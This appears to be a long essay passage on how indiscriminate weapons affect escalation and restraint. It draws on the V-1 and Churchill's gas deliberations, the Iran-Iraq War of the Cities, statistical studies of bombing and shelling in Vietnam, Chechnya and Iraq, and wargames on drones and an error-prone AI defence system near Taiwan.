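The V-1 came closer than any earlier weapon to the autonomous weapons that now worry people. It was a small pilotless jet with a warhead of about 850 kilograms, and an autopilot kept it on course until it dived after a preset distance. Nobody could steer it or call it back. According to The National Archives, British officials recorded it as "pilotless aircraft" for the first few days, and the V stood for *Vergeltungswaffe*, or retaliation weapon. Evans and Delaney call it autonomous in *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, but it did not select its target. Its crew chose a city, and it came down wherever its guidance took it.

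Evans and Delaney count 10,386 V-1s launched at Britain, of which 2,420, or 23%, hit the London region. The table in *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, from the British official history, gives slightly more launches and lists nearly 4,000 V-1s as destroyed by fighters, guns and balloons. Half of the V-1s that reached London came down within about 12.5 kilometres of Tower Bridge, the probable aiming point. They were far too inaccurate for hitting a factory, but the London region covered as much ground as a circle with a radius of 24 kilometres, and the missiles fell most thickly where the most people lived. Evans and Delaney conclude that the V-1 was accurate enough for terror. Churchill recalls in his war memoirs that British scientists forecast in December 1943 that about 25 of every 100 launched would get within ten miles of the aiming point.

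On 6 July 1944, three weeks into the attack, Churchill (1944) told the House of Commons that 2,754 flying bombs had so far killed 2,752 people. He called the weapon "literally and essentially indiscriminate in its nature, purpose and effect" and said it raised grave questions, which he would not discuss that day.

The Herald prints a private minute that Churchill sent the same day to his chief military assistant, General Ismay, asking for "a cold-blooded calculation" of whether using poison gas would benefit Britain. He would use it only if it was life or death for Britain or would shorten the war by a year. If the bombardment of London became a serious nuisance and big rockets followed, he was prepared to "drench the cities of the Ruhr" so that most people there needed constant medical attention. He thought the Germans had not used gas only because they feared retaliation, and that Britain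 could deliver twenty tons for each of theirs.

His advisers took him literally. Ismay's report listed some 60 German cities, and Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, calculated that the RAF had enough mustard gas to contaminate 900 square miles. But they advised against using gas because, according to American Heritage's *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985), it would take aircraft away from more effective bombing and would not decide the war. Germany would also probably retaliate against England, perhaps elsewhere in Europe, and possibly against Allied prisoners. The Press' *Germ warfare plan in 1944* adds that the planners expected gas to slow the Allied armies after a brief advantage. On 29 July Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not defeat "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

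Moral objections may have had little to do with keeping gas off the battlefield in the Second World War. Lewis (2013), in *Churchill and Gas*, a letter to a newspaper from a member of parliament who has written a study of British military planning in the 1940s, maintains that the advisers' report left morality out altogether. He argues that mutual deterrence alone prevented the use of gas, and that the 1925 treaty against it counted for virtually nothing. American records partly support him. In 1943 the US Army rejected a proposal to use gas against Japan, largely because Germany might reply with gas in Europe. Within weeks of Germany's surrender, with that danger gone, General Marshall argued for using it on Japanese troops in their last defences. Japan had produced 7,500 tons of chemical agents and the United States about 135,000. But Admiral Leahy, the president's chief of staff, objected,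 citing Roosevelt's public promise not to use gas first, and Marshall apparently never took the plan to President Truman. American Heritage argues that breaking the promise would have hurt Truman politically, so deterrence was not the only restraint.

The V-1 strengthened Churchill's existing interest in gas warfare, but it was only part of the reason for his 1944 minute. In June 1940 he had wanted to spray mustard gas on any beaches where German troops landed, even if Germany had not used it first, and the 1944 minute also mentions breaking out of Normandy. Langworth (2015) treats the charge that Churchill favoured starting gas warfare as a myth. In the minute, Churchill asked for the option of using gas under conditions that he never judged to have been met, and his advisers talked him out of pressing further.

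Britain's restraint over gas fits the earlier comparison of *E* − *R* with *G*. The V-1 had raised *R*, the harm Londoners suffered while Britain held back, to about 120 deaths a day. Although the V-1 was indiscriminate, Germany was still withholding gas, which could have made *E* much worse if used on London. The advisers also expected *G*, Britain's gain from using gas, to be small. The limit was also clear. In Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling points out that "no gas" avoids the endless questions about how much and where that "some gas" raises. Both governments kept to this limit while bombing each other's cities as hard as they could.

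Allied commanders also considered several kinds of reprisal for the V-1 attacks using ordinary bombs. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the American official history, describes a proposal to send 2,000 heavy bombers against Berlin. The Americans did attack Berlin on 21 June 1944, but they aimed at industrial targets. Another proposal was to publish a list of German cities and destroy them if the V-1s kept coming. This was at least a coercive threat in form, since it would have told the Germans how to avoid the harm. The Allies rejected it because announcing targets would amount to negotiating and would admit that the V-1 was hurting them, and because they did not want to divert more aircraft. General Eisenhower, the supreme commander, wrote that he was "opposed to retaliation as a method of stopping this business".

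The Allies bombed the launching sites. In July and August the two main heavy bomber forces spent about a fifth of their sorties and more than a quarter of their bombs on V-1 and V-2 targets, but the rate of launches barely changed. So the immediate effect of an indiscriminate weapon was to draw bombers away from German industry to ramps in northern France.

The public was more willing than Eisenhower to retaliate. The Ministry of Information's *Home Intelligence Weekly Report* (1944) for 3 August found renewed demands for reprisals in six regions. Some people wanted more "indiscriminate bombing", and others wanted reprisals in kind. Another ministry report, in MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46*, found that most people opposed replying with gas or flying bombs, if only because it might divert aircraft from military targets. Nobody was likely to object to heavier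 bombing of German cities. The V-1 killed about 6,200 people in Britain, far fewer than the Blitz. The bombing of Germany was already close to its limit, so there is no way to tell how much the public's anger would have changed it.

### The War of the Cities, 1984–88

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980 and was soon firing unguided rockets at towns near the border. From 1982 it also used the Scud-B, a Soviet ballistic missile that often missed by half a mile or more. Its range of 300 kilometres was too short to reach Tehran, so Iraqi engineers lengthened the missile and lightened its warhead, which made it even less accurate. Even if a commander aimed one at a refinery, he was in practice firing at the whole surrounding city.

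Iranian leaders believed, correctly, that Iraq was attacking their civilians on purpose. Iraq wanted to make the war unbearable for Iran, which refused to negotiate. For several years Iran responded mainly with aircraft and by shelling the Iraqi port of Basra. Its leaders said they were reluctant to kill Iraqi civilians, many of them fellow Shia Muslims, but they also had no missiles. In March 1985, soon after Libya supplied some Scuds, Iran fired them at Kirkuk and Baghdad. Its earlier restraint was probably due more to a lack of missiles than to moral reluctance.

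In June 1984 the UN Secretary-General persuaded Iran and Iraq to stop attacking purely civilian areas, and observers went to Baghdad and Tehran. The agreement largely held until March 1985, although neither side's weapons had improved. As with the Sussex Pledge, each government promised to stop using its weapons on towns, and the other could see whether it kept its promise.

The bargain broke down as the ground war intensified, and later rounds of city attacks also tended to accompany Iranian offensives or Iraqi efforts to end the stalemate, which is a reason to doubt that stray missiles caused them. In the last and worst round, from late February to April 1988, Iraq fired about 190 of its lengthened missiles at Tehran and other cities, and Iran fired fewer than half as many. The Iraqi missiles killed about 2,000 people, or roughly ten each, compared with fewer than one for each V-1 launched.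 At least a quarter of Tehran's population left the city, many afraid that the next missiles would carry gas.

Iran accepted a ceasefire in July, which gives some support to the rival claim that indiscriminate threats work, though historians disagree about how much. Iran had also lost the Faw peninsula in April, its economy was failing, and the US Navy had destroyed several of its ships. On 3 July the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. Many Iranian leaders believed the attack was deliberate and a sign that the United States was about to join the war in earnest. This mistaken belief, which the third link predicts, helped persuade them to stop fighting. A government that cannot hope to win if the fighting escalates may respond to an atrocity by giving in.

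### Cause, pretext and the accidents that came to nothing

Historians can sometimes tell a cause from a pretext by looking at what leaders wanted before the accident. The accident was probably a pretext if they already had a plan that didn't depend on the enemy's conduct, like the German air force's interest in London, whereas it was a real trigger if the plan did depend on it, like Churchill's request of 20 July, even if the leader was hoping for an accident. Later documents are much weaker evidence, because every government calls its own attack a reprisal. The enemy's reaction to an explanation would be better evidence, but in these four cases the side at fault rarely gave a credible one.

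Case studies of this kind can show that the mechanism has operated. Wilson concluded from repeated sinkings that Germany could not control its submarines, and British crews flew to Berlin after a German navigational error. The cases cannot show how often the mechanism operates, because they are famous for what followed them and because restraint leaves fewer records. If Churchill had raised the use of gas at dinner instead of in a written minute, historians might know only that Britain did not use it.

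Histories of escalation tend to leave out accidents that did not lead to it. On 1 April 1944 American bombers mistook the Swiss town of Schaffhausen for a German target and killed 40 people. The United States apologised and paid compensation, and Switzerland stayed neutral. Switzerland had little to gain from any other response, and the same may be true of most governments after most accidents. If there were fifty such accidents for every one that led to escalation, as in August 1940, a weapon that distinguished poorly between civilians and military targets would rarely cause escalation on any one night, but an army that launched hundreds every night might cause it soon. Estimating the true ratio requires counting every strike in an area, including those that provoked no response, as quantitative studies of bombing try to do.

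## Statistical studies of indiscriminate violence

Only a few wars have left records of nearly every strike, and the best come from wars against insurgents in Vietnam, Chechnya and Iraq.

*Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas 2011) calls violence selective if the attacker picks out individuals on suspicion, and indiscriminate if the attacker picks people for something they share, such as the village they live in. The second definition covers deliberate attacks on whole communities, but also weapons that cannot hit one house without hitting its neighbours, even if the attacker wishes the neighbours no harm.

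They also give the best-known reason to expect indiscriminate violence to backfire. If an army kills only people who help the insurgents, a villager can stay fairly safe by not helping them. If the army bombs everyone, staying out of the rebellion doesn't make the villager safer, and joining it may bring some protection. This is the third link of the five-link claim, applied to a villager instead of a government. Other scholars expect the opposite, because villagers may blame the insurgents for drawing fire, or conclude that insurgents who cannot protect them are going to lose.

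### Random shelling in Chechnya

In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) used something close to a natural experiment. Between June 2000 and December 2005, Russian artillery at two bases fired on Chechen villages for reasons that had little to do with the villages. The gunners at Shali, who fired 71% of the strikes, followed a doctrine of shelling at random times on random days, without evidence of enemy movement, to make travel dangerous for insurgents. At Khankala, the shelling was mainly due to accidents and alcohol. One Russian commander said that soldiers "get drunk as pigs, lob out a few shells, claim combat pay" and then get drunk again.

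Lyall counted 159 strikes, which killed at least 265 people. Of the 147 settlements within range, 73 were shelled at least once. He paired each shelled village with a similar one that was not shelled, matching them on population, poverty, terrain, recent insurgent attacks and several other factors, and counted the attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike. The average fell from 2.11 attacks to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The shelling therefore seems to have prevented about half an attack per strike, a reduction of 24%, and the reduction was clearest where shells had killed or wounded someone. Attacks in neighbouring villages did not rise, so the insurgents had not simply moved there.

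The main weakness is that a comparison between villages cannot detect an effect they all share. If the shelling of one village angered fighters across Chechnya, attacks would rise in shelled and unshelled villages alike, and the comparison would miss the increase. Lyall mentions that the insurgents also retaliated against Russian brutality with suicide bombings and mass hostage-takings, which are hard to trace to particular shellings by counting attacks in each village. He also warns against extrapolating beyond 90 days. In *Random or Retributive?*, Souleimanov and Siroky use ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages. They accept that random shelling and deliberate retribution both reduced attacks locally and for a short time, but argue that this does not show that indiscriminate violence is effective.

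### Bombing in Vietnam

Kocher and colleagues found the opposite in South Vietnam. They combined American records of nearly every bomb load with monthly ratings of more than 10,000 hamlets. American officers in the districts rated each hamlet from 1 (full government control) to 5 (full control by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents).

Pilots mostly bombed places that the Viet Cong already held, so bombed hamlets would have had worse ratings even if bombing had no effect. The researchers therefore took hamlets that had the same rating in July 1969 and compared the December ratings of those bombed in September with those of the rest. Of the hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74% of the bombed ones were still under full Viet Cong control in December, against 51% of the others. In the other categories, bombed hamlets also tended to move towards the Viet Cong, or to move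 away from them more slowly than unbombed hamlets did.

Commanders might still have chosen to bomb the hamlets they were about to lose. To address this, the researchers used each hamlet's ratings in July and August to predict whether aircraft would bomb it in September. This works only if those ratings affected December's rating solely through the bombing and September's rating. The resulting estimates are too large to take literally. One version implies that being bombed at all raised a hamlet's rating by 9.2 points, on a scale where it could change by at most 4. A simpler comparison of closely matched hamlets gives a more believable estimate, that bombing made a contested hamlet about 10 percentage points less likely to be under moderate government control three months later. None of these methods fully accounts for fighting on the ground, for which the researchers had no data.

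Dell and Querubin made a cleaner comparison in the same war. American planners helped target air strikes with an algorithm that rounded its scores, so hamlets with almost identical scores could fall on either side of a threshold and receive different amounts of bombing. The bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. Dell and Querubin also compared neighbouring military regions and found that a strategy of overwhelming firepower probably led to more insurgent attacks than one that tried harder to win people over. Their method does not depend on the ratings of earlier months, so it makes the direction of the Vietnam result much more convincing, whatever the size of the effect.

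### Civilian deaths in Iraq

The shelling in Chechnya and the bombing in Vietnam both came from the government's side. *Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro, 2012) compares civilian deaths caused by both sides in Iraq: those caused by the American-led Coalition and those caused by insurgents while attacking soldiers. It uses weekly data on Iraq's 104 districts from February 2004 to February 2009, including 168,730 insurgent attacks and a count of civilian deaths based largely on press reports.

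Whether somebody is walking past a window when a bomb goes off is largely a matter of chance. For their comparison, the researchers could therefore treat the number of civilians the Coalition killed in a district in a given week as roughly random, after allowing for how violent the district had recently been. The data support this, since the number killed one week did almost nothing to predict the number killed the next (a correlation of 0.04), while the number of insurgent attacks was very similar from week to week (0.95).

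When the Coalition killed civilians, insurgents attacked more often. In a comparison of districts with similar recent histories, each civilian the Coalition killed led to about 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 people in the following week. A typical incident killed two civilians, so in an average district of 277,000 people it led to roughly one more attack (0.16 × 2 × 2.77 ≈ 0.9). The increase lasted two to five weeks. When insurgents killed civilians, attacks on the Coalition fell, but only for about a week. In the comparison of similar districts, that fall was too small to distinguish from chance.

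The size of these effects depends heavily on the method. In Condra and Shapiro's main regression, the estimated effect of a Coalition killing is 0.0027 attacks per 100,000 people, about one-sixtieth of the matched estimate, and the regression explains only 0.2% of the variation in weekly changes in attacks. Civilian deaths influenced the insurgency, but they were a poor predictor of the next week's attacks.

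In the matched comparison, the reaction to a Coalition killing was more than twice as large in Sunni districts, where the insurgency was most popular, as in mixed ones. Insurgent killings had no detectable effect in Sunni districts. Condra and Shapiro's tables show that mixed districts also reacted to Coalition killings, although they write in their abstract that these districts did not.

Their explanation is that civilians give or withhold information to punish whoever hurt them. Coalition killings led to more of the attacks that neighbours can most easily report, such as roadside bombs. Later work on tips supports this. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* links civilian deaths in Iraq to changes in how much people told the Coalition. In *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, Wright, Condra and colleagues found that Afghans whom insurgents had harmed gave more intelligence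 to the security forces. Compensation also seems to help. Between 2004 and 2008 Coalition forces made more than 4,000 condolence payments to Iraqi victims, and insurgent violence fell where they paid. This suggests that Iraqis cared about what the Coalition had intended, and that some of the anger after an accident can be reversed.

### Why the findings differ

Lyall's findings may differ from those of Kocher and colleagues partly because Lyall counted attacks, while the Vietnam researchers measured control. A village that insurgents fully control may see few attacks because they have no opponents left there to attack. Shelling could in principle have reduced attacks in some Chechen villages by giving insurgents control of them, but this is hard to reconcile with the insurgency's decline over the course of the war, from at least 10,000 fighters to no more than 750 by Lyall's figures.

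The insurgents also differed. The Viet Cong were a disciplined party organisation with help from North Vietnam, and a hamlet that wanted them gone could do little about it. Chechen groups had 10 to 25 fighters and were mostly organised by village. Lyall thinks such groups had to listen when their neighbours complained that the fighters were getting people killed.

Whether civilians could avoid being attacked explains the outcome in Vietnam better than the outcome in Chechnya. A Vietnamese farmer could not escape the bombs by refusing to help the Viet Cong. The whole hamlet might have escaped by driving them out, since aircraft mostly left government areas alone, but no individual could do that. In Chechnya, the shells fell more or less at random, so nothing villagers did could reliably prevent them. By the same logic, villagers should have joined the insurgents in large numbers, but insurgent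 attacks fell.

This puzzle has at least two possible explanations. Villagers may have believed that quieter insurgents would mean fewer shells, and pressed them to hold back. If the shelling was as random as Lyall's method requires, that belief was wrong, but it would still have led villagers to apply pressure. Or the shells may have worked physically, by making it dangerous to move around. So many lay unexploded in the forests that humanitarian organisations had to ship firewood to four heavily wooded districts. Lyall's data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the difference matters because only the first involves how people respond to threats.

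The amount of violence may matter too. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes a study by the political scientist Yuri Zhukov of 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012, followed by data from 71 other countries. He concluded that moderate repression is the worst choice for a government because it creates enemies without destroying their ability to fight, while overwhelming repression can also destroy that ability. Drones that kill a few civilians every week would fall at the lower end of this range, where Zhukov expects violence to provoke resistance.

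Bias in the records could hide some of the backlash. *Strategic Reporting* presents a formal model of how governments and human rights groups disclose illegitimate violence. In the model, a government has the strongest reason to conceal such violence when it loses the most public support because of it, so official figures will tend to understate that loss. This is less of a problem for Lyall, who used human rights groups and the press as well as official sources, than for anyone who uses only an army's own count of the civilians it has killed.

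### Whether bombing civilians coerces governments

Studies of insurgents examine how villagers respond to violence, but the claim about deterrence depends on how governments respond. The main evidence on governments comes from bombing campaigns. The belief that bombers could win wars by themselves grew out of the First World War, when, according to the history blog ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), armies were desperate to avoid repeating the stalemate in the trenches.

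In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) analysed all 33 strategic air campaigns of the twentieth century to that date and studied five of them in detail. He concluded that killing civilians with conventional bombs rarely makes a government concede. Governments concede when bombing convinces them that their military plans will fail, which is coercion by denial. His most telling comparison is between the American bombing of North Vietnam in 1965–68, which failed, and that of 1972, which succeeded even though the population was less exposed. By 1972 the North was trying to conquer the South with a conventional offensive, which needed far more supplies than guerrilla war, and aircraft could destroy those supplies.

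Pape gives reasons why civilian deaths have so little effect. States at war usually care greatly about the territory in dispute, and conventional bombs kill fewer people than their advocates expect. Even the bombing of Japan killed 900,000 of its 70 million people by his count, which is at the high end of estimates. About 8% of Japanese industrial workers were absent in 1945. People under heavy bombing also tend to concentrate on staying alive rather than overthrowing their leaders. After the war, 62% of Germans from unbombed towns said they had trusted their national leaders, compared with 48% of those from heavily bombed towns.

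That is still a noticeable drop, and VoxEU's *How Allied bombing and propaganda undermined German morale during WWII* presents later research finding that the bombing did weaken German morale. This is consistent with Pape's main point, because the German government fought on anyway. Light bombing may instead strengthen morale. In Britain, people who had lived through heavy raids were less likely to want Berlin bombed than people who had not. A drone campaign that kills a few people in each of many towns probably resembles light bombing more than heavy bombing.

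In *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), Horowitz and Reiter tested these ideas on attempts at coercion through air power between 1917 and 1999. According to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013), they counted 53 attempts, 19 of which succeeded. Success was more likely when the target's armed forces were vulnerable, but neither the vulnerability of its civilians nor its type of government made a difference. The second result is a problem for the idea that threats against civilians work better on leaders who answer to voters. However, with only 53 cases, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

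Governments also choose when to bomb civilians, and this can distort the results in either direction. If they turn to cities out of desperation, as Kocher and colleagues suspect they often do, the bombing will look less effective than it is. *Denial vs. Punishment* (Nakao 2017) models the opposite case, in which two evenly matched sides attack each other's forces until one is nearly exhausted, and the other then attacks its civilians to hurry the surrender. Bombing cities would then appear to win wars that the fighting between armed forces had already decided, although in the model it can still shorten them.

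### What carries over to states with missiles

The fall in insurgent attacks after shelling in Chechnya is the result least likely to carry over to a war between states. The insurgents lived and moved where the shells landed, so shelling could disrupt them. A government's missiles are usually far from the towns that drones hit, and killing civilians in those towns does nothing to stop a launch. Lyall's method also could not count attacks made elsewhere, which are the most worrying kind of retaliation in a war between states.

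The findings on blame probably apply better to wars between states, though with more of the blame falling on the attacker. People in a mixed Iraqi district could blame either side, and sometimes blamed the insurgents. People under attack from a foreign state have less reason to blame their own army, so they are more like people in the Sunni districts, who blamed the Coalition for the civilians it killed but did not blame the insurgents for those they killed. Pape cites interviews in which 40% of Japanese spoke of their wartime hatred of Americans and only 11% said they had felt no ill will, even though the interviewers were Americans and their army was occupying the country.

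Avoidability should matter more between states than it did in the villages. A farmer could not expel the Viet Cong alone, but a government can accept a bargain for everyone by ordering its forces to stop shelling a town. That makes a believable promise of safety more valuable, and a weapon that breaks the promise more harmful. This is an inference from how governments work, and none of the village studies tests it.

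Pape's results seem to suggest the opposite. If killing civilians hardly influences governments, then a country whose drones kill them by accident loses little leverage. But most of the campaigns he studied had large aims, such as making a government surrender territory or accept defeat. Asking an enemy to keep sparing cities is a much smaller demand, and the enemy only has to continue what it is already doing. Pape maintains that deterrence is easier than coercion. He cites a study in which 63% of deterrent threats succeeded, compared with 24% of threats meant to change an enemy's behaviour, although he doubts that the two samples are comparable. Threats against cities could therefore help limit a war even if they do almost nothing to win it.

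Pape exempts nuclear weapons from his argument. He thinks no state could hold out against nuclear punishment, so a believable nuclear threat against civilians should work where conventional bombing fails. He also expects such threats to be rare when the target has nuclear weapons, because it can reply in kind. Researchers cannot test either prediction statistically with any confidence, since only one government has used nuclear weapons in war, and its enemy had none.

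## Wargames and survey experiments

Wargames let researchers see how people respond to different versions of an invented crisis. Historians cannot do this with real events, for example by rerunning August 1940 with accurate bombers to see whether Churchill would still have sent aircraft to Berlin. In a wargame, people with relevant experience play officials or commanders, read a scenario and decide what to do, while observers record their decisions and the arguments behind them. Researchers use surveys to ask many more people shorter questions.

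### One crisis with one fact changed

Most wargames give every player the same information, so researchers can't tell which part of the scenario produced the outcome. A comparative wargame, like a medical trial, randomly assigns players to one of two versions of a crisis that differ in a single fact. The games run at about the same time, so that events in the news affect everyone alike. If teams given different versions behave differently, the changed fact is the most likely reason. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) used this design to test whether military planners react differently to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft.

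Each team discusses the problem and makes one joint decision, so 28 players in seven teams yield only seven results. Hundreds of games would be ideal, but officers have little time to spare. Notes on the discussions partly make up for the small samples, because they show what the players worried about and which options they rejected.

Players also have nothing real to lose, and Lin-Greenberg warns that these low stakes and a compressed timetable may make them bolder than they would be in a real crisis. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that games push people to act when real governments often wait. The two, both analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also complain that most games described as analytic lack proper controls and statistics. A bias towards action makes restraint harder to measure. But if it affects both versions of a crisis equally,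 the difference between them can still be informative, so the comparisons deserve more trust than the raw number of teams that chose to attack.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In Lin-Greenberg's scenario, Dakastan, an American ally, has a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. Both countries are fictional so that officers could speak without fear of revealing secrets. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane over Dakastan, and the wreckage lands in Katunia. Three teams read that the plane was an MC-12 whose four crew members had died, and the other four read that it was a Predator drone. All the players had military experience, and each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

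All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunia, and none of the four that lost a drone did. One of the drone teams moved its flights farther from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another wanted fighter escorts for future drones and threatened sanctions. A third made a formal protest, raised its alert level and ordered another reconnaissance flight, and the fourth sent aircraft near the disputed area as a show of force. Two of the teams that lost a crew would also have sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, although they knew this was risky and illegal.

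There were only seven teams, but the split was complete. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, chance would put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 tries. That is fairly good evidence that the difference was real, but weaker evidence of its size in other crises or among people other than Americans with military experience.

Lin-Greenberg calls the pattern "remote-controlled restraint." The loss of a machine provokes a milder response than the loss of a crew, so the crisis is easier to contain. He argues that losing a drone creates less need to damage the enemy's forces or defend a reputation for toughness. People also feel less anger over a machine, and anger makes them more willing to take risks.

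The players' conversations fit both reasons. Members of the drone teams made jokes, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". The mood in the other games was much darker. But players in every game spent more time on the practical arguments, and the drone teams worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected that doing nothing would invite further attacks. No player spoke of reprisal or vengeance, perhaps because officers learn the laws of war. Politicians facing an angry public might be less careful.

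A follow-up survey gave a similar story to 158 American military officers and offered them five responses: doing nothing, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show of force, or an air strike on the missile site. The officers chose milder responses on average when the aircraft was a drone. The survey also separated the presence of a crew from the deaths of its members, which had gone together in the games. When the pilot was rescued or captured, officers still wanted a stronger response than they did for a drone, so deaths do not fully explain the difference. The officers may also have been reacting to the attempt to kill an American, whether or not it succeeded.

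### From a lost machine to dead civilians

These experiments test how people react when an enemy destroys their drone, not when an enemy's drone kills their civilians, so the mild reaction to the first is not a reliable forecast of the reaction to the second. If anything, Lin-Greenberg's explanation suggests a stronger reaction to civilian deaths. He attributes his players' restraint to the fact that nobody was aboard the drone. A drone that hits an apartment block kills people, so by this reasoning the government under attack should behave more like the teams that lost a crew. He also notes that severe acts of aggression, such as attacks on a country's own territory, may produce hatred rather than anger.

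The games do not show whether the residents' deaths would provoke more or less than the loss of a crew. They might still provoke less, because the airmen died in a deliberate attack while the residents may have died in an error, or they might provoke more, because the residents were not soldiers.

The conversations contain some indirect evidence about what officers expect. A fighter pilot on one of the drone teams argued against air strikes because of the high risk of casualties among Katunia's population, and a teammate predicted that Katunia would certainly respond to a strike. A team that had lost its crew decided against bombing the wreckage partly because Katunian civilians might die. Another chose to hit military hangars because the risk of killing anyone there was low. These players assumed that killing people on the other side would make the crisis worse, and they chose their actions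 accordingly. This is only an expectation about a fictional enemy, but real planners base their decisions on similar expectations.

The distinction between practical and emotional reasons also helps with the third link of the five-link claim, which an adversary can reach through calculation or grievance. Lin-Greenberg's players mostly calculated, asking what response would prevent the next attack. An officer who asks the same question about an error-prone drone will see that retaliation cannot improve its software but might persuade its owner to ground it. On this view, the adversary gives up restraint to force a change that it still believes the owner can make. That would be escalation, but not out of the despair that the claim describes, and it would leave room for a deal to keep the drones away from towns.

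A country under drone attack may even benefit if the attacker cares little about losing drones. It can then shoot them down over its own towns without much risk of escalation, which protects civilians directly without attacking anyone's city. However, in a further wargame Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to attack a rival's drones in the first place. This is close to Leys's prediction that unmanned weapons will make crises more frequent and less dangerous. The argument also assumes that the drones are cheap enough to lose, and Lin-Greenberg accepts that mounting losses could eventually provoke a stronger reaction, especially from a country with a small fleet.

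### A misfire in the Taiwan Strait

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports on another wargame, in which 214 national security experts in 48 teams faced a crisis centred on a machine's mistake. Researchers at Stanford University and its Hoover Institution designed the game mainly to compare people with language models, but the human results matter on their own.

The players acted as senior American officials advising the president during a confrontation near Taiwan in 2026. Boats of China's maritime militia were manoeuvring dangerously close to an American aircraft carrier and its escorts, and militia members had fired light weapons at a US helicopter. The commander of the American ships wanted to switch on a new defence system that used AI to link their weapons and choose targets. The system could fire by itself or leave the final decision to a person. The players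 learned that full autonomy would make the defences 25 to 30% more effective.

Each team then recommended rules of engagement, which are instructions about when forces may fire. Players could select several from a list of seven, ranging from holding fire at all costs to letting the software both pick targets and shoot. The researchers randomly varied how often the system had assessed threats correctly in testing (70 to 85% or 95 to 99% of the time) and how much training its crew had (basic or extensive).

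Neither fact had a detectable effect on the rules that teams recommended. This is surprising, because the two systems differed greatly in accuracy. If the software judged 300 approaching boats, it would misjudge 90 at 70% accuracy and three at 99%, though some of those errors would be missed threats rather than attacks on harmless boats.

The study could easily have missed a moderate effect because of its sample size. If the teams were split evenly, about 24 saw each level of accuracy. That would probably be enough to detect a large difference, such as 30% of teams choosing an order at one level and 70% at the other, but probably not a difference between 45% and 55%. The instructions may also have affected the result. They ranked the president's priorities, with the lives of American service members first, damage to the ships second and avoiding escalation third. Players who followed that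 ranking might have paid more attention to how well the system protected the ships than to how often it fired at the wrong boat.

If the result holds up, it weakens the idea that governments will keep poorly discriminating weapons out of difficult settings without outside pressure, because these experts were not noticeably more cautious when the weapon was worse. It also gives no support to the fear that accurate weapons make fighting more likely, because the experts were not noticeably readier to use the better one. Both conclusions apply to a defensive weapon on a warship under threat. Officials deciding whether to send drones over a town would have more time and be less distracted by immediate danger to their own forces.

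In the second half of the game, the president approved the system whatever the teams had recommended. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer opened fire on militia boats and killed a significant number of people. The researchers told every team that the weapon had not performed as intended, but they varied China's reaction. In one version, China claimed control over the seas and airspace around Taiwan, and intelligence suggested that its leaders saw a chance to take the island. In the other, China denounced the attack and announced exercises but called for calm, and its boats withdrew.

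China's reaction did change what the players chose, but their own earlier choices mattered too. Teams that had taken an aggressive action in the first half had a 94% probability of doing so in the second, compared with 65% for teams that had taken a de-escalatory one. The researchers counted almost any military move as aggressive, including preserving the status quo, so the 65% is less alarming than it sounds. The result suggests that what a government does after an accident depends partly on how it was already handling the crisis.

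### Who the players were and who died

The Taiwan game comes closer than Lin-Greenberg's to testing whether machine errors make an adversary abandon restraint, but it does not test how the adversary would respond. The players acted for the country whose weapon misfired and decided how to manage the other government's anger, which the designers had scripted. To learn whether a government drops its restraint when foreign software kills its people, researchers would need players on the Chinese side of that incident.

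There was also no comparison with a human mistake, because every team learned that an automated system was involved. Without a version in which a frightened gunner fired at the same boats and killed the same number of people, nobody can say whether the software made the crisis better or worse.

The victims' status was also ambiguous. The maritime militia consists largely of fishing crews whom China uses to press its claims at sea, and some of them had already shot at a helicopter in this scenario, so American officials could reasonably have seen them as a hostile force. In the script, however, the Chinese public mourned them as "fishermen" and heroes. This ambiguity is realistic, because one side can see a defensive error where the other sees a massacre of civilians, but it makes the game a poor guide to cases in which everybody agrees that the dead were civilians.

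A later version reversed the countries but did not solve the main problem. The journalist Keating (2026) took part in autumn 2025 and described the session in the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. The players, mostly congressional staff and China specialists, played senior Chinese military leaders. Their defence system was similar and had been 95% accurate in tests, and they recommended using it only if a person gave the final order to fire. It malfunctioned anyway, fired on an American ship and killed US service members. American politicians demanded retaliation, and Washington moved towards a formal alliance with Taiwan.

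So the players were again on the side at fault, and this time the dead were plainly military. Keating reports that every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. One session is thin evidence, and the participants may have been more cautious because the game was about AI accidents. Still, the session suggests that officials are reluctant to give up the final decision, even when assured that the system is reliable. That reluctance offers only limited protection against mistakes, since the scenario assumed that the system could fail with a person supervising it.

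Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover wargames, has run games on AI and escalation for several years with players on both sides of invented conflicts, so changing the players' nationality is practical. For this question, the most important change would be to have them play the government whose people were killed, and to vary only the cause of the deaths.

### Autonomy as a signal

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by RAND, an American research institute, draws on a wargame in which both sides had AI and autonomous forces. During the conflict, players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve and commitment.

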